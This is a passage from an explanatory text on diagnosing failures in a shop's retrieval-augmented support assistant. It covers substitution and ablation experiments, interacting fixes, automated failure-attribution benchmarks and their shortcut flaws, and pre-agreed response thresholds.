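*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* distinguishes retrieval failures, in which the search doesn't find the evidence, from packing failures, in which the evidence is found but left out of the text the model reads. Suppose the model didn't see the rule in 70 conversations, and in 25 of them the search had found it but the harness cut it to save space, so better search software wouldn't help those 25 customers.

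For the other 45, the developers need to look at what the assistant searched for. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) attributes the failure to the search software only if the query was reasonable. If the assistant searched only for "return deadline", the query was at fault because it left out faulty goods. If the assistant had enough evidence and still gave a wrong answer, *Doctor-RAG* looks for the first mistake in the model's reasoning.

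### Supplying the missing passage by hand

In the table, the assistant succeeded in 12 of the 30 conversations where it had the rule, or 40%. If that rate held across all conversations, a search that always found the rule would double the score from 20% to 40%.

The developers can test this by substitution, replacing one part's output with a correct version and running the rest as usual. When they add the faulty-goods rule to the context by hand in all 100 conversations, the score rises only to 26%.

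The prediction failed because the two groups of conversations differed in more than whether the search had found the rule. Some customers had hinted at a problem, for example by writing that the kettle had been "a disappointment". Those hints helped both the search find the rule and the assistant guess that something was wrong. The other 70 customers gave no hints, and supplying the rule raised successes among them only from 8 to 14.

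Component measures are good for choosing what to test, but they can't show what a change will achieve. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a visual tool for comparing retrieval systems, first measures performance and sorts the failures by likely cause, then lets the user test a suspected cause by intervening directly.

Developers can test the assistant with only the passage that contains the answer, then with that passage among the others the search normally returns. If the assistant succeeds only with the passage alone, the other passages are probably causing the failure. Developers can also substitute other parts, for example by correcting an order record or giving a stronger model exactly the same context. If the stronger model also fails, the context is a more likely cause than the model.

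Teams also need to rerun the failures without changing anything, because some will succeed the second time by luck. Even the rise from 20% to 26% could be luck, since with 100 conversations per version, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to about 11 percentage points.

### Two changes that help only together

The developers next read some of the conversations in which the assistant had the rule and still refused the return. It never asked whether anything was wrong with the item. The system prompt contained the line "Do not ask the customer unnecessary questions", which someone had added after the assistant kept asking for order numbers it already had.

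Removing one part or setting at a time and measuring the effect is called ablation. Anthropic's engineers did this with lines of Claude Code's system prompt when they investigated its decline. The shop's developers remove the line about questions, first with the original search results and then with the rule supplied by hand:

| | Line kept | Line removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Original search results** | 20% | 24% |
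| **Faulty-goods rule supplied** | 26% | 82% |

Supplying the rule alone raises the score by 6 points, and removing the line alone raises it by 4. Both gains are small enough to be luck. If the two effects simply added, the score would be 30%, but making both changes raises it to 82%. Without the rule, the assistant has no reason to ask about a fault, and even with the rule, the line instructs it not to ask.

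Van der Maden and colleagues advise teams to change one variable at a time, measure the effect, and record whether they kept or reversed the change. This makes it easier to tell what caused an improvement. But a developer who followed the advice strictly would have tried the rule, seen no clear gain, and reversed it, then done the same with the prompt, and so would have recorded both of the needed changes as failures.

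The number of combinations doubles with each possible change, so six changes have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, which would take 6,400 conversations to test at 100 each. A team can test fewer versions by making all six changes at once and, if the score improves, undoing each one in turn while keeping the other five. This takes seven versions besides the original. In the shop's case, undoing either of the two important changes would send the score from 82% back to about 25%, so the developers would know that they need both.

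This method has the opposite weakness because it can miss changes that duplicate each other. The shop's $100 refund limit appears in both the system prompt and the code that checks payments. Removing it from the prompt might cause no improper refunds because the code still blocks them, and removing it from the code might cause none in 100 conversations because the model usually follows the prompt. If a developer concluded that neither was necessary and removed both, the shop would soon pay refunds above $100.

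Supplying the rule by hand was only a test, so the developers still need a permanent fix. They could store the two return rules in one passage, so that a search for either finds both. They should then rerun the counterpart tasks, in which the kettle works but the customer dislikes its colour, to check that the assistant hasn't started giving refunds to everyone it questions.

### Finding the first wrong step

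With agents, the visible failure may also come long after the mistake that caused it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts agents with traditional programs, which raise an error at the point of failure. An agent that looks up the wrong customer may continue for ten more steps and end with a polite message. Someone who reads only the end of the trace might try to fix the message instead of the lookup.

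*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, which may come after the first mistake. If one part of a system invents a fact and the part that checks facts misses it, the decisive step is the missed check. By this definition, if the shop's assistant requests a $150 refund and the code that enforces the limit lets it through, the code is at fault. The shop may still want to fix the prompt, but fixing the code blocks over-limit refunds whatever causes the assistant to request them.

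Experts don't always agree on which step was decisive in a failed run. When annotators labelled 220 failed runs for this study, their agreement was 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the responsible part of the system (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). They settled uncertain cases by discussion.

Readers also need to know what input the model received. The study's main automatic method found the decisive step in about 30% of runs with the full trace, but in only 17% with just the outputs, without the inputs to each step or a description of the system. A harness that logs only the assistant's messages and tool calls therefore discards much of the evidence. The shop's log should record the exact context for every model call, including the retrieved passages and the version of the system prompt.

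### Can software find the step?

Reading traces takes time, so researchers are trying to automate it, a task they call failure attribution. Who&When, an early benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports the benchmark's initial results as 25.5% of decisive steps found in one part and 8.8% in the other.

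Newer methods do better. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) deals with cases where later steps look worse than the original mistake, which happens often. In one run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps trying to recover. A method that scores each step by itself will tend to blame one of the recovery attempts. The paper's method uses a language model's internal attention patterns to estimate which earlier steps each later step relied on, and passes some of the blame back to them. It found the right step in 47.6% of test runs on the first part of Who&When and 34.5% on the second, compared with 39.7% and 21.8% for the best competing method using the same model. The second part's test set has only 29 runs, half of that part's 58, so 34.5% is about ten runs.

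Chen and colleagues' newer benchmark, TraceElephant, is also hard. Letting the method rerun parts of the failed task raised its accuracy at naming the responsible step only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Accuracy at naming the responsible part of the system was higher, at about 66%, and training can help with that. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model together with its harness, and it beat the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14.2 points at naming the responsible agent on the same benchmark.

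High scores on these benchmarks can be misleading. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some step and then inserting an error. Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 of these runs, all by one agent, in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the error in 56% to 59% of them. A simple word-based classifier that looked at each step in isolation found it every time, because the inserted steps were worded differently from the others. Diagnosing a real failure often requires comparing a step with the rest of the run, which this classifier could not do.

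Models trained on the benchmark's labels learned another shortcut. The agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error in these runs, so the models could locate the error by where the reasoning ended. They scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. A team that chose its diagnostic tool by benchmark score could easily end up with one of these models.

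Many failures may not have a decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer service runs and could confirm one in only 66, or 11%. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the task, and the researchers labelled the point where it stopped. A rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests, but it did little better than chance on the failures with a confirmed step. The refused kettle is a similar case, because the assistant failed to ask a question and so left no wrong action for a tool to find.

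*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids labels by testing whether a diagnosis works. A model reads a failed run from a simulated online shop, then chooses one step and a replacement action. Software restores the shop's records to the moment before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. It repeats this process five times with the new action and five times with the original one. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The comparison is important because 27.7% of attempts succeeded when the software restarted runs at a random step and changed nothing.

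In one run, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries, and the agent failed because its email to him was missing or incomplete. Seven of the 13 models tested wrote a new email that led to success in all five attempts, compared with one of five for the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead identified the refund one step earlier as the error and raised it from 2.66 to 12.26 euros. The agent then failed all five attempts, compared with three successes in five when the refund was left unchanged.

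Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points (95% interval from 40 to 63). No model was clearly better than any other once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons, and there were five failures that none of the models could repair. The diagnoses also varied from run to run. When GPT-6 Luna examined the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them.

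These are strong results for suggesting where to look, but they come from failures that small models made repeatedly in a simulated shop. A successful repair also shows only what the agent should have done in that run. Developers still have to work out which instruction, document or tool would lead it to do that next time, which they can test by substitution and ablation.

### Agreeing on a response before measuring

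A correct diagnosis won't improve the product if nobody has to act on it. One of van der Maden's participants described findings that arrived late in development, when colleagues preferred to release the product and deal with the problem later, which left the team with known faults that nobody would commit resources to fixing. Another participant wanted rules of the form "if outcome X then we take action Z". Such rules are easiest to agree on before anyone has seen a low score.

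Van der Maden and colleagues suggest that for each part of the application, a team should write down its most likely failure, how the team would detect it, and what it could adjust. The shop could add a threshold and an owner, and check 100 conversations a week against the list:

| Result | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Any improper payment | Staff approve every refund until the cause is fixed | Lead developer |
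| Needed passage missing in more than 10 conversations | Check the query, the search and the length limit, in that order | Developer responsible for search |
| Passage present but decision wrong in more than 10 conversations | Read the traces, then test changes to the prompt | Developer responsible for the system prompt |
| Two policy documents disagree | Decide which is right and correct the other | Director of customer service |

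The thresholds have to allow for chance. Suppose the needed passage is normally present in 95% of conversations. If the shop investigated whenever a weekly sample fell below 95%, it would investigate in about 38% of weeks even if nothing had changed, and the developers would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. If it investigated only when more than 10 passages were missing, it would have a false alarm in about 1% of weeks. It would still have about a 90% chance of noticing in the first week if the true rate fell to 85%.

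The participant who described the late findings starts from the outcomes the team wants to avoid. He works out which hazards could lead to them, turns the hazards into requirements for the product, and links every test to a requirement. When a test fails, the team knows which requirement the product has broken, though it may still have to find out why.

One objection to fixing the rules in advance is that people often discover what matters only while they are grading. A fault in the test, rather than in the product, can also trigger a rule. The shop can allow for both problems by having most of its rules start an investigation rather than dictate a fix, and by revising the rules on a set date each month. Improper payments are an exception, because the shop loses money while people discuss them. Van der Maden and colleagues based their recommendations on what their more successful participants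 did and on related work. They did not test whether teams that adopt the recommendations build better products.

The owner also needs the authority to make the change. If the search keeps missing the rule on faulty goods because two departments publish separate return policies, the developer responsible for search can report the problem but can't fix it. Someone who can tell both departments to combine their documents should own that row of the table.
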